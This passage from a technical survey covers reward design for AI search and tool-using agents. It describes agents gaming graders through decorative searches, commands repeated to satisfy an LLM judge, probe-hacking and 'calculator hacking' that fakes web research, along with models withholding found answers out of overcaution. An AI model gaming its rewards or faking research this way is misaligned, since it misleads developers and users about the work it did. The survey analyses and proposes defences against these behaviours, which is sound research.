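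This works only if the grader fixes the list of questions in advance. Otherwise, the agent that gave only the fare would pass on 100% of its claims. The grader should also report the share of questions answered and use the log to separate necessary abstentions from avoidable ones. For example, the agent could have given the bicycle charge, which was on a page it had opened.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) prevents easy credit for inaction by multiplying two success rates, one for acting when the agent should and one for abstaining when it should. An agent that always abstains therefore scores 0. Agents must also indicate that they are abstaining. In 17.8% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent took no critical action but didn't say why. Giving these silent runs full credit would have raised the score of one model, Kimi K2.5, by 24.1 percentage points.

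An instruction not to guess can make an agent too cautious if it doesn't know the penalty for a wrong answer. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that such an instruction led some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, to withhold answers even when they had found the right information. Stating the penalty in the prompt would at least let the agent judge how sure it needs to be.

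### Scoring undated sources

Undated sources create a similar opportunity. Suppose an answer has ten claims: five with current sources, three with stale sources and two with undated ones. The agent then learns to replace the three stale sources with undated pages containing the same information.

| How the grader treats undated sources | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as current | 70% | 100% |
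| Leaves them out | 63% | 100% |
| Gives no credit without other evidence | 50% | 50% |

Only the third method removes the incentive. The grader should accept a printed date, a validity period in the text, or a later source that confirms the fact, and it should not require a date for facts that cannot change.

The share of undated sources also shows how uncertain the score is. In this example, 50% of the claims have sources shown to be current and another 20% have undated sources, so the true share with current sources is between 50% and 70%. After the switch, the range widens to 50–100%, which would alert a reader to the change.

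### What a charge per call does

Checking whether a source is current takes extra tool calls. If the score deducts points for each call, a check is worth making only if its expected benefit exceeds the deduction. Suppose a correct claim earns 1 point, an outdated claim earns 0, and the deduction for a check is 0.05 points. If the check has a 4% chance of correcting an outdated claim, its expected benefit is 0.04 points, so the agent gets a higher expected score by skipping it.

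| Treatment of an outdated claim | Expected benefit of checking | Net effect of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Currency is not graded | 0 | −0.05 |
| It earns 0 instead of 1 | 4% × 1 = 0.04 | −0.01 |
| It loses 3 instead of earning 1 | 4% × 4 = 0.16 | +0.11 |

In the second row, an agent that skips the check on 100 claims saves 5 points and loses 4, so its score rises by 1 point although four more of its claims are outdated. In the first row, skipping the check always raises the score, however often the facts change. *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) proves a general version of this for agents that analyse video. If every tool's gain in accuracy is smaller than the lowest deduction for using a tool divided by (1 + the penalty for a wrong answer), answering directly scores higher than using any tool.

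Agents trained with such penalties do search less. In *AI-SearchPlanner* (2025), an agent averaged 2.26 rounds of search planning with no penalty, and the number fell towards one as the researchers raised the penalty. Answer quality improved slightly at first and then declined steadily, so a small penalty may have removed searches that weren't helping. *ToolSciVer* (2026) found a clearer benefit when it rewarded efficiency in an agent that checks scientific claims. Calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per example, while accuracy rose by four to five percentage points on two test sets. Neither study graded whether sources were current, so neither shows how these incentives affect checks of source dates.

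A developer can estimate what a tool call is worth by measuring how much accuracy the agent loses for each call it skips, as *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) does. If skipping 100 calls loses four correct answers, the average call was worth 0.04 points. The estimate has to come from a test that marks outdated answers as wrong, or it will undervalue checks on dates.

The penalty can vary between calls. *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a uniform penalty can suppress necessary searches, and instead uses one aimed at avoidable calls. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) doesn't penalise a shopping agent for most extra lookups, but does penalise every unjustified change to the customer's basket. A search agent could likewise make a few checks without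 penalty for each claim that is likely to change.

### Cost-aware leaderboards

Leaderboards can avoid choosing a price for each call by reporting cost separately. They usually show a Pareto frontier, the agents for which no rival is both cheaper and at least as good. Kapoor and colleagues do this for nine benchmarks in coding, web use, science and customer service. On one science benchmark, o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost of GPT-5, which scored 30%. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) does the same for agents that play games. Neither leaderboard includes a score for evidence or source dates.

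Kapoor and colleagues publish their logs, so others could add such scores. This would be useful because the team found, when reading the logs, that some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task.

AstaBench comes closest to grading evidence. One of its tasks, the ScholarQA-CS2 benchmark that Hwang and colleagues examined, scores an answer by averaging its citation recall, citation precision, relevance and coverage. Asta Scholar QA, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 87.7% at about $0.13 per question, while OpenAI Deep Research scored 79.4% at $1.80. Bragg and colleagues attribute the lead of Asta Scholar QA and two other top systems to their citations. But an answer with full marks for relevance and coverage could still score 50% with no valid citations.

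AstaBench uses dates only to limit what agents can find. Its standard search tools for ScholarQA-CS2 return only papers from before 1 May 2025, so that newer papers don't affect the comparison. An agent gets no separate credit for noticing that a later study has overturned an earlier one. No published cost-aware leaderboard appears to grade whether an agent's sources are current. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compares cost with the precision and recall of facts in health answers, a related but different test.

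A leaderboard could show the joint pass rate, the share of questions answered and the share of undated sources beside the cost. It would also need enough questions to make the differences meaningful. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan (2026) analysed 58,197 results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and compared each agent on the frontier with the next more expensive one. In 27 of the 35 comparisons, the data were insufficient to establish that the more expensive agent was more accurate.

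## How tool calls earn credit without contributing to the answer

Penalizing tool calls can lead an agent to skip useful searches, but if each call earns credit, the agent can collect it with searches that have no effect on the answer. These searches are decorative calls, and some researchers call the practice tool-call hacking. In the ferry example, an agent that remembers that the service began in 1962 might run a search, ignore the results and write 1962. Its log would show a valid search followed by a correct answer, just like the log of an agent that had looked up the date.

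### Why counts and formats invite decorative calls

Developers who want an agent to research its answers can reward things a program can easily check, such as the number of searches, the format of each query or the presence of a citation. These checks are much easier to run than a perturbation test, but they can't show whether the agent used what it found.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as compression. A developer cares about many things, including whether the agent read the page and took the claim from it, but a reward reduces them all to one number. Several kinds of behaviour then get the same score, and training tends to favour whichever is easiest to produce. The result is reward hacking, in which the model's score rises while the work the developer wanted fails to improve or gets worse.

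During training, a model attempts the same question many times, and some attempts include a pointless search by chance. If those attempts score higher, training makes pointless searches more common, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

Suppose a developer gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for each valid search. An agent that remembers the answer and runs five useless searches scores 1.5. An agent that finds the answer with a single search scores 1.1. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several runs on the same question and gives each one an advantage:

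- Advantage = (the run's reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

A positive advantage makes the behaviour in that run more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If the group contains only these two runs, the average is 1.3 and the standard deviation is 0.2. The remembered answer gets an advantage of +1 and the researched answer gets −1, so training discourages the research.

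A smaller bonus may not help. The table shows the advantages with bonuses of 0.1 and 0.01 per search, first for the two correct runs alone and then with a third run that answers incorrectly without searching.

| Group | Bonus per search | Remembered, five useless searches | Researched, one search | Wrong, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct runs | 0.1 | +1.00 | −1.00 | – |
| Two correct runs | 0.01 | +1.00 | −1.00 | – |
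| With a wrong run | 0.1 | +1.00 | +0.37 | −1.37 |
| With a wrong run | 0.01 | +0.75 | +0.67 | −1.41 |

When every run in a group is correct, the runs differ only in the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that difference however small it is. This is especially likely on questions the model can answer from memory, so the bonus has the most influence where the agent has little need to search. Without the division, a smaller bonus does have a smaller effect.

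### What a gate, a cap or a charge changes

A gate on correctness gives credit for searches only when the final answer is right. Without one, an agent could run 12 useless searches, answer wrongly and still score 1.2, which is more than the 1.1 for a correct answer with one search. The gate reduces that 1.2 to 0. But the remembered answer still scores 1.5 because it is correct.

A developer can also cap the number of searches that earn credit, or subtract points for searches. The table gives the score for a correct answer under five rules.

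| Rule | No search | One search | Three searches | Five searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for each search | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 for each search, only if the answer is correct | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 for the first search only | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 for the first search, −0.05 for each later one | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| No bonus, −0.05 for each search | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

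A cap on credit for searches removes the reward for padding a run with extra ones. Adding a penalty for each search lowers the score of a padded run, but an agent that needed three searches then scores no better than one that answered from memory. With only the penalty, answering from memory scores highest whenever the memory is right.

Under each rule, the score depends only on whether the answer is correct and how many searches the agent made. A correct answer recalled from memory after one unnecessary search therefore gets the same score as a correct answer that needed one search. The reward can distinguish them only if it depends on whether the search affected the answer, which a training method called Proof-of-Use aims to achieve.

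### A browser used as a calculator

OpenAI found a related behaviour in models it had already released. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call it "calculator hacking". The model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic and behaves as though it had searched the web. They report that the behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking lists what appears to be the same behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" and classes it as deceptive.

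The cause is less well documented. A forum comment by Jayjader quotes a passage, apparently from a research post that OpenAI published in December 2025, attributing the behavior to a training bug that "inadvertently rewarded superficial web-tool use". That would fit the arithmetic above, since a reward for using the web tool would be the same whether the model used it for a sum or a search. But the comment is second-hand evidence, and the later paper by Williams and colleagues doesn't give a cause.

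Williams and colleagues had an LLM judge read samples of ChatGPT conversations, including the model's reasoning, to measure how common the behaviour was. They found it in 11.0 per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 per 100,000 (about one in 2,800) from GPT-5.4. These rates count all replies, including those in which the model never opened the browser, so the rate must be higher among replies in which it did. Other false claims about tools, such as invented results, were about six times as common in GPT-5.4.

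Before looking at GPT-5.4's real conversations, the researchers tried to predict its rate. They took conversations with GPT-5.2, cut them off after a user message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. This method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, about 1/21 of the real rate. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of three. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between their test environment and the real one. Decorative calls may therefore be hard to find in a test that doesn't reproduce the tools as users encounter them.

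The researchers say the same kind of simulation would have revealed the behaviour in GPT-5.1 before release. But they ran that check afterwards, and it covered only one, fairly common behaviour.

Calculator hacking differs from an ignored search because the model may well have used the result of the calculation. If a test changed the tool's output, the answer might change too, which would suggest that the call was useful. But the call still gives the false impression that the model consulted a source. If the log recorded the kind of result each call returned, graders could see that this one did not return a page.

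### Over-searching and lazy searching

Some training studies have changed one part of a reward at a time and recorded how the tool calls changed. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to pick the better of two long answers to a question. The model can search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical papers for evidence before it decides. To create about 27,000 training examples, the researchers had an LLM answer each question once with a relevant document and once without it, and treated the answer written with the document as the better one.

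The judging model earns 1 point for picking the right answer and up to 0.5 more for choosing a suitable search tool. The extra credit is behind a gate, so a wrong pick earns nothing. Hu and colleagues compared this reward with two alternatives:

| Reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Correct choice, plus gated credit for tools | It searched for evidence and picked the right answer 91% of the time on three test sets. |
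| Correct choice only | Lazy searching: it avoided the tools, gave shorter responses and became less accurate. |
| Correct choice, plus ungated credit for tools | Over-searching: it made too many calls, both in training and in testing. |

Doubling the weight of the gated credit made no statistically significant difference to accuracy, so the gate seems to have mattered more than the weight. However, the study describes the two bad patterns without counting the wasted searches.

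A simplified calculation shows why the gate helped. Suppose the model can either run a search, ignore the results and guess, which is right half the time, or read the evidence and be right 91% of the time. Both choices earn the tool credit when it is available.

| | Decorative search and a guess | Judgement from evidence | Gain from using evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the gate | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00 | 0.91 + 0.5 = 1.41 | 0.41 |
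| With the gate | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 | 0.91 × 1.5 = 1.37 | 0.62 |

The gate makes accuracy worth 50% more, so the model gains more by reading what it finds. This works because the model couldn't do the task well from memory. Another model of similar size, trained on the same examples without tools, was right only 68% of the time. If an agent could nearly always answer the questions from memory, reading the evidence would hardly improve its accuracy, so the gate would give it little reason to read.

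Hu and colleagues suggest that the ungated model over-searched because it still earned credit when its judgement was wrong. That may not fully explain the extra searches, because the tool credit has a fixed maximum and searching more can't keep raising the score. The model may also have made extra calls because they raised its chance of including the tool that earned the credit.

### Repeated commands that satisfied a judge

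An LLM judge can assess more than the number of calls, but an agent may learn what satisfies the judge. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Lean4AgenticRL* while training agents to fix software and carry out tasks by typing commands. They divided each run into stages, such as reproducing a fault or testing a repair, and gave credit for each stage that met its goals. Ordinary programs checked some goals, and an LLM judge checked the rest.

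A goal might require the agent to repair a program, test it, and try again if the test fails. The agent could mislead the judge by running the same test several times without repairing anything in between. The log would then contain repeated attempts, as the goal required, but no progress.

Wang and colleagues responded with fixed rules that can only take points away. If the rules also gave credit for good commands, the agent could learn to collect that credit, which would recreate the problem. Before any penalty, the reward for each step combines the outcome of the task with the result of the stage:

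| | Stage meets its goals | Stage fails |
|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Task not solved | −0.8 | −1.2 |

A step that breaks a rule gets −1, unless it would already have scored −1.2. A pointless command in an otherwise perfect run therefore drops from 1.5 to −1, while the useful steps around it keep their credit.

The researchers use these stage rewards only when none of the runs on a task succeed or at least 75% do. Otherwise, each step gets 1 or −1 based only on the run's outcome, since comparing successes with failures already gives the model plenty to learn from. This limits the chances to exploit the judge. But the stage rewards still apply to tasks where most runs succeed, and there a small difference in process credit can decide which runs training favours.

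Wang and colleagues tested the rules by training a model with 9 billion parameters for 30 steps with and without them. Before training, the model solved 44.0% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults. It solved 49.4% after training without the rules and 56.0% after training with them. Training without the rules raised the number of repeated commands to 66.8% above the untrained model's level, while training with them almost eliminated these repeats. The model trained without the rules also made 18.7% more tool calls than the one trained with them. The comparison appears to rest on one training run per version, so the exact gap in accuracy is uncertain, but the change in behaviour is large.

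A judge can have a low average error rate and still be easy to exploit. When another LLM reviewed 5,912 of the stage rewards, it disagreed with only 4.8% of them. But training doesn't sample those errors at random, and it can make one kind of empty behaviour common if the judge accepts it.

The rules would also catch only part of the problem in a search agent. They could penalise an agent that remembers 1962 and sends the same query five times, but not one that sends five different queries and ignores all the results.

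### Process scores that rise while results fall

A tool call can be reasonable on its own and still be unnecessary. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers, which included choosing, ordering and trimming shots and adding sound and transitions. One LLM judge scored each turn of the run, while a separate judge and automatic checks scored the finished result.

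They compared training that rewarded only the result with two versions that also rewarded individual turns. In one, the weight on this process reward stayed constant for all 50 training updates. In the other, it stayed constant for 20 updates, fell to zero over the next ten and remained there. The table shows the results on 81 new tasks, where "final edit" means the tasks on sound and transitions.

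| | Untrained | Result only | Constant process reward | Process reward phased out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Score for choosing shots | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Score for the final edit | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Tool calls per run | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
| Runs that hit a limit before finishing | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

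With a constant process reward, the model kept collecting evidence and often ran out of time or space before delivering a result. After about 30 updates, its process reward was still rising while the score for its finished work was falling, so a developer who watched only the process reward would have thought training was going well.

Zhao and colleagues think the judge encouraged behaviour that helped at first, such as looking at the footage before cutting it, and that the model then overused it. This differs from a search that never had any purpose, because looking at a clip once may be essential, even though looking at it a tenth time probably isn't. A judge that scores turns one by one may approve of both.

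Phasing out the process reward kept much of the early benefit. The model trained this way still looked at more footage than the one trained on results alone, but it finished far more of its runs than the one trained with a constant process reward. The schedule may not suit other tasks, because the researchers chose it after seeing when the constant reward began to fail. They also seem to have trained each version only once, although they repeated the tests four times.

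Even the constant reward improved the final edit, the longest of the four tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a long run contains many good and bad turns, which a single score for the result can't distinguish. Removing process rewards from the start would have lost this benefit.

For a search agent, phasing out the credit for searches would bring the scores of 1.5 and 1.1 back to 1 each. The agent would no longer gain from useless searches, but it would also have no reason to search when it remembers the answer. Lazy searching could then return, as it did in Hu and colleagues' experiment, which rewarded only correct choices. To prevent this, a developer could include more questions about recent events, which the agent can't answer from memory.

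### Warning signs in the log

A grader can look for signs of decorative calls in a complete log, but honest research can produce all of them.

| Pattern | What the grader looks for | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated queries | The agent sends the same query again after it has already received a result. | The first result was incomplete or out of date. |
| Irrelevant pages | The agent opens pages that have nothing to do with the question. | A snippet was misleading, or two places share a name. |
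| Unused results | Nothing from a result appears in the later reasoning, queries or answer. | The agent learned that there was nothing new to report. |
| An early answer | The answer appears in the agent's reasoning or a query before any page contains it. | The agent is checking what it remembers. |
| A tool used for another purpose | A browser call returns a calculation instead of a page. | The task needed a calculation, and the agent describes it as one. |
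| Identical call counts | Nearly every run stops at the number of calls that earns full credit. | The agent's instructions ask for that number. |

Repeated queries are the easiest to detect automatically. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, one rule penalises the third identical command in a row. Another penalises running a command again in the same stage if the agent has changed nothing since the last run. The second rule suits software, where most results stay the same until someone edits the code. It works less well on the web, where a timetable can change without any action by the agent. A grader should therefore allow a repeat after an error, or when the agent has reason to think the page has changed. *Lean4AgenticRL* does not report how often its six rules flag legitimate steps.

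Unused results are harder to interpret. Suppose the ferry agent makes four calls to find out when the last boat leaves:

1. It opens the operator's current timetable, which gives 18:00.
2. It searches for recent changes to the timetable and finds none.
3. It tries the harbour authority's page, which doesn't load.
4. It opens a travel forum, where the newest post is two years old.

The answer cites only the timetable, so three of the four calls look unused, but the second was a sensible check on whether the timetable was current. Penalizing every uncited result would teach the agent to skip that check or to cite pages that contributed nothing. A fairer rule would credit a search that could have changed the answer, even if it didn't.

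The step after an irrelevant page also helps the grader judge the call. An agent that opens a page about the wrong Gannet Island and then adds "Port Ellery" to its query has used the mistake to refine its search. If it opens several unrelated pages and never changes its approach, the calls are more suspicious.

An early answer is weak evidence that the search contributed nothing, because checking a remembered fact is good practice. The agent's response to sources that disagree with it is stronger evidence. If it remembers 1962, finds 1964 on two reliable pages and still writes 1962 without explanation, the search probably didn't affect the answer. If every page agrees with its memory, a grader can't tell from the log whether the search contributed, and the citation may be post-rationalised.

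The total number of calls is also a weak sign. In the video-editing study, the best-scoring model made almost twice as many calls as the one trained on results alone (99.5 compared with 52.2), so a rule that flagged any large increase in calls would have flagged the best model. Looking at the number of calls together with the share of unfinished runs and the quality of the results would have been more informative.

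As with post-rationalised citations, most flags will be wrong when the behaviour is rare. At GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking, if a check caught every case but also wrongly flagged 1% of other replies, only about 3% of its flags would be correct. Such a check could help a developer choose which runs to read, but automatically penalising flagged replies would mostly penalise honest ones.

These signs are more useful for comparing versions of an agent than for judging a single run. Before training, a developer can run the agent on a fixed set of questions and record how often each sign appears, which gives a baseline for ordinary retries and dead ends. If unused results or repeated queries become more common during training while accuracy stays flat, the developer should read a sample of the new calls and check what behavior the reward is reinforcing.

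## Rewarding a tool call for its effect

Some researchers reward a tool call only if its result changes the model's conclusion, instead of counting searches. This is practical during training because the developer controls what the tools return and can interrupt a run to ask for an answer. One method, Proof-of-Use, edits a tool's result and checks whether the model still rates it as helpful. Another, TACO, compares the model's answers before and after a call.

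### How Proof-of-Use works

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines tool-call hacking as an agent earning high training rewards through valid tool calls and correct answers while its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. The paper applies the term only to retrieval tools such as search engines. A failed calculation usually shows up in the answer, but an agent can ignore a web page without any visible sign. The paper describes two symptoms. The agent falls back on one tool or one fixed pattern of calls, and changing the tool's results doesn't change its reasoning or answer.

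Their agent has four tools: a web search engine, a page reader, a search tool for a fixed document collection, and a tool that summarises entries from a database of linked facts. Each returned item has an identifier. From its second step on, the agent must begin its reasoning by saying whether the last results were helpful, "yes" or "no". After a "yes" it lists the identifiers of the items it relies on, and after a "no" it writes "null".

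The reward for a run is the average of three parts:

- Reward = (citation + perturbation + answer) / 3.

The citation part checks the format of each step. A step earns +1 if it contains a "yes" with identifiers that exist or a "no" with no identifiers, and −1 otherwise. The run's citation score is the average of its step scores. If the run's basic format is invalid, the whole run scores −1 and the three parts don't count.

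For the perturbation part, the training software picks one step at random, edits the tool's result and measures how the probability of a "yes" changes. The edit depends on the agent's verdict:

| Verdict | Edit | Reward | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Replace the cited text with text on an unrelated topic | The fall in the probability of "yes" | From 0.9 to 0.3 earns 0.6 |
| No | Replace one result with a passage that an LLM wrote to look relevant | The rise in the probability of "yes" | From 0.1 to 0.7 earns 0.6 |

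An agent that is just as confident after the edit as before it earns nothing from this part.

The answer part mixes two scores:

- Answer = α × support + (1 − α) × correctness.

An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores how well the cited evidence supports the answer. The weight on this score, α, is high while the agent is usually wrong and falls as its average correctness rises. With invented settings, α might be 0.95 when average correctness is 20%, 0.5 at 50% and 0.05 at 80%. The reasoning is that a weak agent rarely finds the right answer, so it would learn little from correctness alone at first, but it can learn early to write answers that match its evidence.

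### What an agent can earn without using its sources

An agent can earn +1 from the citation part at every step by marking every result unhelpful, because that satisfies the format. The other two parts discourage this, but their effect changes during training.

The table compares five agents that all give the correct answer. Under its assumptions, a verdict that responds to the edit earns 0.6, and the judge gives no marks for support when the agent cites nothing. "Early" means that the answer part depends only on support, and "late" means that it depends only on correctness, though in practice α never quite reaches either extreme.

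| What the agent does | Citation | Perturbation | Early reward | Late reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the answer from a page and cites it | 1 | 0.6 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Answers from memory and cites a relevant page that agrees | 1 | 0.6 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Answers from memory after a pointless search, and truthfully marks the results unhelpful | 1 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Answers from memory after marking every result unhelpful, whatever it contains | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
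| Answers from memory without searching | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

An agent that gives only "no" verdicts loses 0.53 early in training but only 0.2 late, because the support score has faded by then. Even early on, the support score may not reliably penalize this behavior. The formula sets it to zero only if the agent never searched or no step had a valid format. A "no" is valid, so the judge receives an answer with an empty list of evidence, and the score depends on how the judge handles that.

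Late in training, a pointless search also raises the reward from 0.33 to as much as 0.87 when the model answers from memory, so the reward can still encourage the tool calls it was designed to prevent.

The post-rationalised citation is harder to fix because it receives the same reward as the faithful one throughout training. The perturbation test checks the agent's verdict about the page, not its final answer. An agent can recognise that the history page is about the Gannet Island ferry, mark it as helpful, cite it and then write 1962 from memory. It still passes the test, because its verdict would change if the page were about something else.

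Value substitution would catch this agent, and its edit is subtler than replacing the whole page. An agent can react to a ferry page being replaced with one about tax law just by recognizing that the topic changed, and a model that notices edited evidence might react to the style of the LLM-written passages. Checking how the edit affects the final answer would be a stronger test, but the agent would have to finish a second run.

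### What the results show

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on example runs that GPT-5 had generated, then trained it with the rewards on two sets of questions. They mainly compare their agent with DeepResearcher, which was trained with rewards for format and correctness, and DeepResearcher+, a version they retrained with the same tools as their agent. The table gives an LLM judge's scores for correctness.

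| Question set | Proof-of-Use | DeepResearcher | DeepResearcher+ | GPT-5 examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 67.2 | 64.3 | 61.7 | 45.5 |
| 2Wiki | 78.0 | 66.6 | 67.4 | 41.9 |
| Natural Questions | 67.2 | 61.9 | 58.7 | 56.0 |
| TriviaQA | 89.6 | 85.0 | 82.1 | 60.6 |
| MuSiQue | 34.1 | 29.3 | 26.5 | 12.4 |
| Bamboogle | 74.6 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 35.2 |
| PopQA | 61.2 | 52.7 | 54.5 | 41.4 |
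| Average | 67.4 | 61.8 | 60.2 | 41.9 |

Proof-of-Use scores highest on every set, although its lead on Bamboogle is only about two answers out of 125 questions. On F1, which here measures word overlap with the reference answer, another agent beats it on HotpotQA, TriviaQA and Bamboogle. Ma and colleagues describe DeepResearcher+ as trained from scratch, so the GPT-5 examples may also explain part of the gap. Training on those examples alone produced a weak agent, but it could have made the later training more effective.

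The agent also performed better with unfamiliar tools. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it scored 45.6 with a search tool it had never used, compared with 38.9 for DeepResearcher. Adding an irrelevant tool lowered the agent's score by 1.7 points and DeepResearcher's by 7.1.

Higher accuracy doesn't show that the agent makes fewer decorative calls. Ma and colleagues' evidence for that is mostly the mix of tools. DeepResearcher+ made 94.6% of its calls to the web search engine and only 3.2% to the page reader, while the Proof-of-Use agent spread its calls more evenly. The small page-reader share suggests that DeepResearcher+ worked mainly from snippets. But an agent that chose its tools at random would have the most even mix, and snippets may be enough for many simple factual questions.

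A more direct test replaced the text of a tool's results with the word "content". DeepResearcher continued as if it had found the information it needed, while the Proof-of-Use agent marked the result unhelpful and tried another tool. This is encouraging, but the paper shows only one step from each agent and says the pattern was consistent without giving a rate. It is also much easier to notice that a page is empty than that it contradicts a remembered date.

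The researchers then varied the reward and compared the training curves:

- With two perturbations per run instead of one, training was steadier and reached a higher score.
- With a fixed average of support and correctness, the agent learned more slowly and reached a lower ceiling.
- Without the support score, training was unstable and often collapsed in its later stages.

These comparisons measure performance, not how often the agent ignored its sources. The written analysis also omits the comparison with no perturbation, which would best isolate the perturbation's effect. Running the planting probe or value substitution on the finished agent would have tested the central claim more directly.

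### Comparing answers before and after a call

*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures a tool call's effect on the answer itself. The agent answers questions about images and can write code to crop, enlarge or rotate an image, or to do a calculation. The training software makes the model stop reasoning and answer just before the code runs, and again after the model has seen the result and reasoned about it. A program scores each answer as 1 if it is right, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is unreadable.

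- Value of the call = score after − score before.

The value also determines which parts of the run get credit or blame for the final answer. The ferry examples below are invented, and in each one the question is about either the last boat on 1 October or the year the service began.

| Before | After | Value | Ferry example | Credit or blame for the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +2 | The agent remembers 19:30 and finds 18:00. | The whole run gets credit. |
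| Right | Wrong | −2 | It remembers 18:00 but believes an old timetable that gives 19:30. | The call and the later reasoning get the blame. |
| Right | Right | 0 | It remembers 1962 and finds 1962. | Only the reasoning before the call gets credit. |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | It remembers 19:30 and opens the old timetable. | Only the reasoning before the call gets the blame. |

A search that changes nothing has no value here, even if the agent cites the page it found. Proof-of-Use gives full reward to the 1962 answer that the agent justified after the fact, but this method removes most of that reward. It also makes sense not to penalise the failed call, because an agent that doesn't know the answer should keep searching.

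Ordinary outcome rewards would penalize the whole run for a wrong answer, including the correct reasoning at the start. The rule for misleading calls avoids this. For runs with such calls, Feng and colleagues turn off the separate reward based on the call's value and rely on the penalty for the wrong answer.

A call that contributed nothing, and so has a value of 0, can still be favoured because the training compares runs on the same question. If four runs have values of −2, 0, 0 and 0, each of the three calls with a value of 0 gets an advantage of 0.58. The effect is small because this part of the reward has a weight of 0.15.

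TACO averaged 68.1% on 12 image benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best of the similar agents tested. On one visual-search benchmark, it took 2.3 seconds per question, while that agent took 3.6. Feng and colleagues attribute the speed to fewer tool calls, but they report response times and lengths rather than the number of calls.

The agents in this comparison had different training data, so the 4.4-point lead isn't all due to the reward. On five of the benchmarks, the full method averaged 72.0%. Giving the whole run the credit or blame for the final answer lowered this to 70.0%. The paper gives no test score for the same model trained only on correctness, so it's hard to tell how much rewarding the value of each call adds. In the training curves, however, the full method ended with a higher correctness score than training on correctness alone.

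#### Answers written for the probe

Feng and colleagues also found a way to game the probes, which they call probe-hacking. In one version of the reward, they added the two scores instead of subtracting them:

| Before and after | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong, right | 0 | 2 |
| Right, wrong | 0 | −2 |
| Wrong, wrong | −2 | 0 |

When the two probe scores were added together, the agent earned the most reward by writing its answer early in its reasoning, where both probes would copy it. Its correctness score rose faster than in the other versions at first, then levelled off and ended below the score from ordinary training on correctness. This version averaged 67.5% on the five benchmarks. Subtracting one probe score from the other removes the incentive to answer early, because an early right answer raises both scores equally and the increases cancel out.

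The defence covers only tricks that raise both scores, and an agent could instead lower the first one. It might write a wrong guess in place of an answer it knows, make an unnecessary call and then give the right answer, for a value of +2. Even an unreadable first answer followed by a right one would earn +1. Feng and colleagues argue that a positive value requires the tool call and the reasoning after it to change the outcome. But an agent could use that later reasoning to reveal what it already knew. They don't report seeing this. A developer could look for it by asking the same question in a fresh conversation without tools, and checking whether the model answers correctly there but fails the first probe.

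Applying the method to web research would take more work. Nearly all the runs in the study had a single call, and when a run has several, the calls share one value. Suppose an agent has to find which company runs the ferry and then find that company's timetable. If the software prompted the agent for an answer after each search, the first search would have no value, because the agent still couldn't give the time. The method also needs answers that a program can check, which rules out most long reports.

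### Rewarding citations in longer research

For long reports, developers now use LLM judges that score citations or check an answer against a rubric (a list of criteria). The resulting rewards depend on whether a source supports a claim, not on whether the agent used the source.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent with a citation reward:

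- Citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of cited sources that the agent retrieved.

The claim score combines whether the cited text supports the claim with whether it is relevant. An answer that cites only retrieved pages still earns 0.4 even if none of them relates to its claims. An uncited claim gets full marks if the judge rates it as needing no citation, so an agent could also raise its score by making vaguer claims.

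The rubric should discourage vague answers. An LLM writes the first criteria for each question from search results, then adds more during training by comparing the agent's attempts. Some of the new criteria penalise bad habits. Shao and colleagues give the example of an agent copying passages word for word to raise its citation precision, but they don't report how often that happened. In a test with a single question, they did find that answers containing irrelevant Python code became less common after the LLM added a criterion against it.

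Shao and colleagues continued one training run both with and without the citation reward, and the two versions performed about equally well. In their main run, they used the reward for only the first 650 steps.

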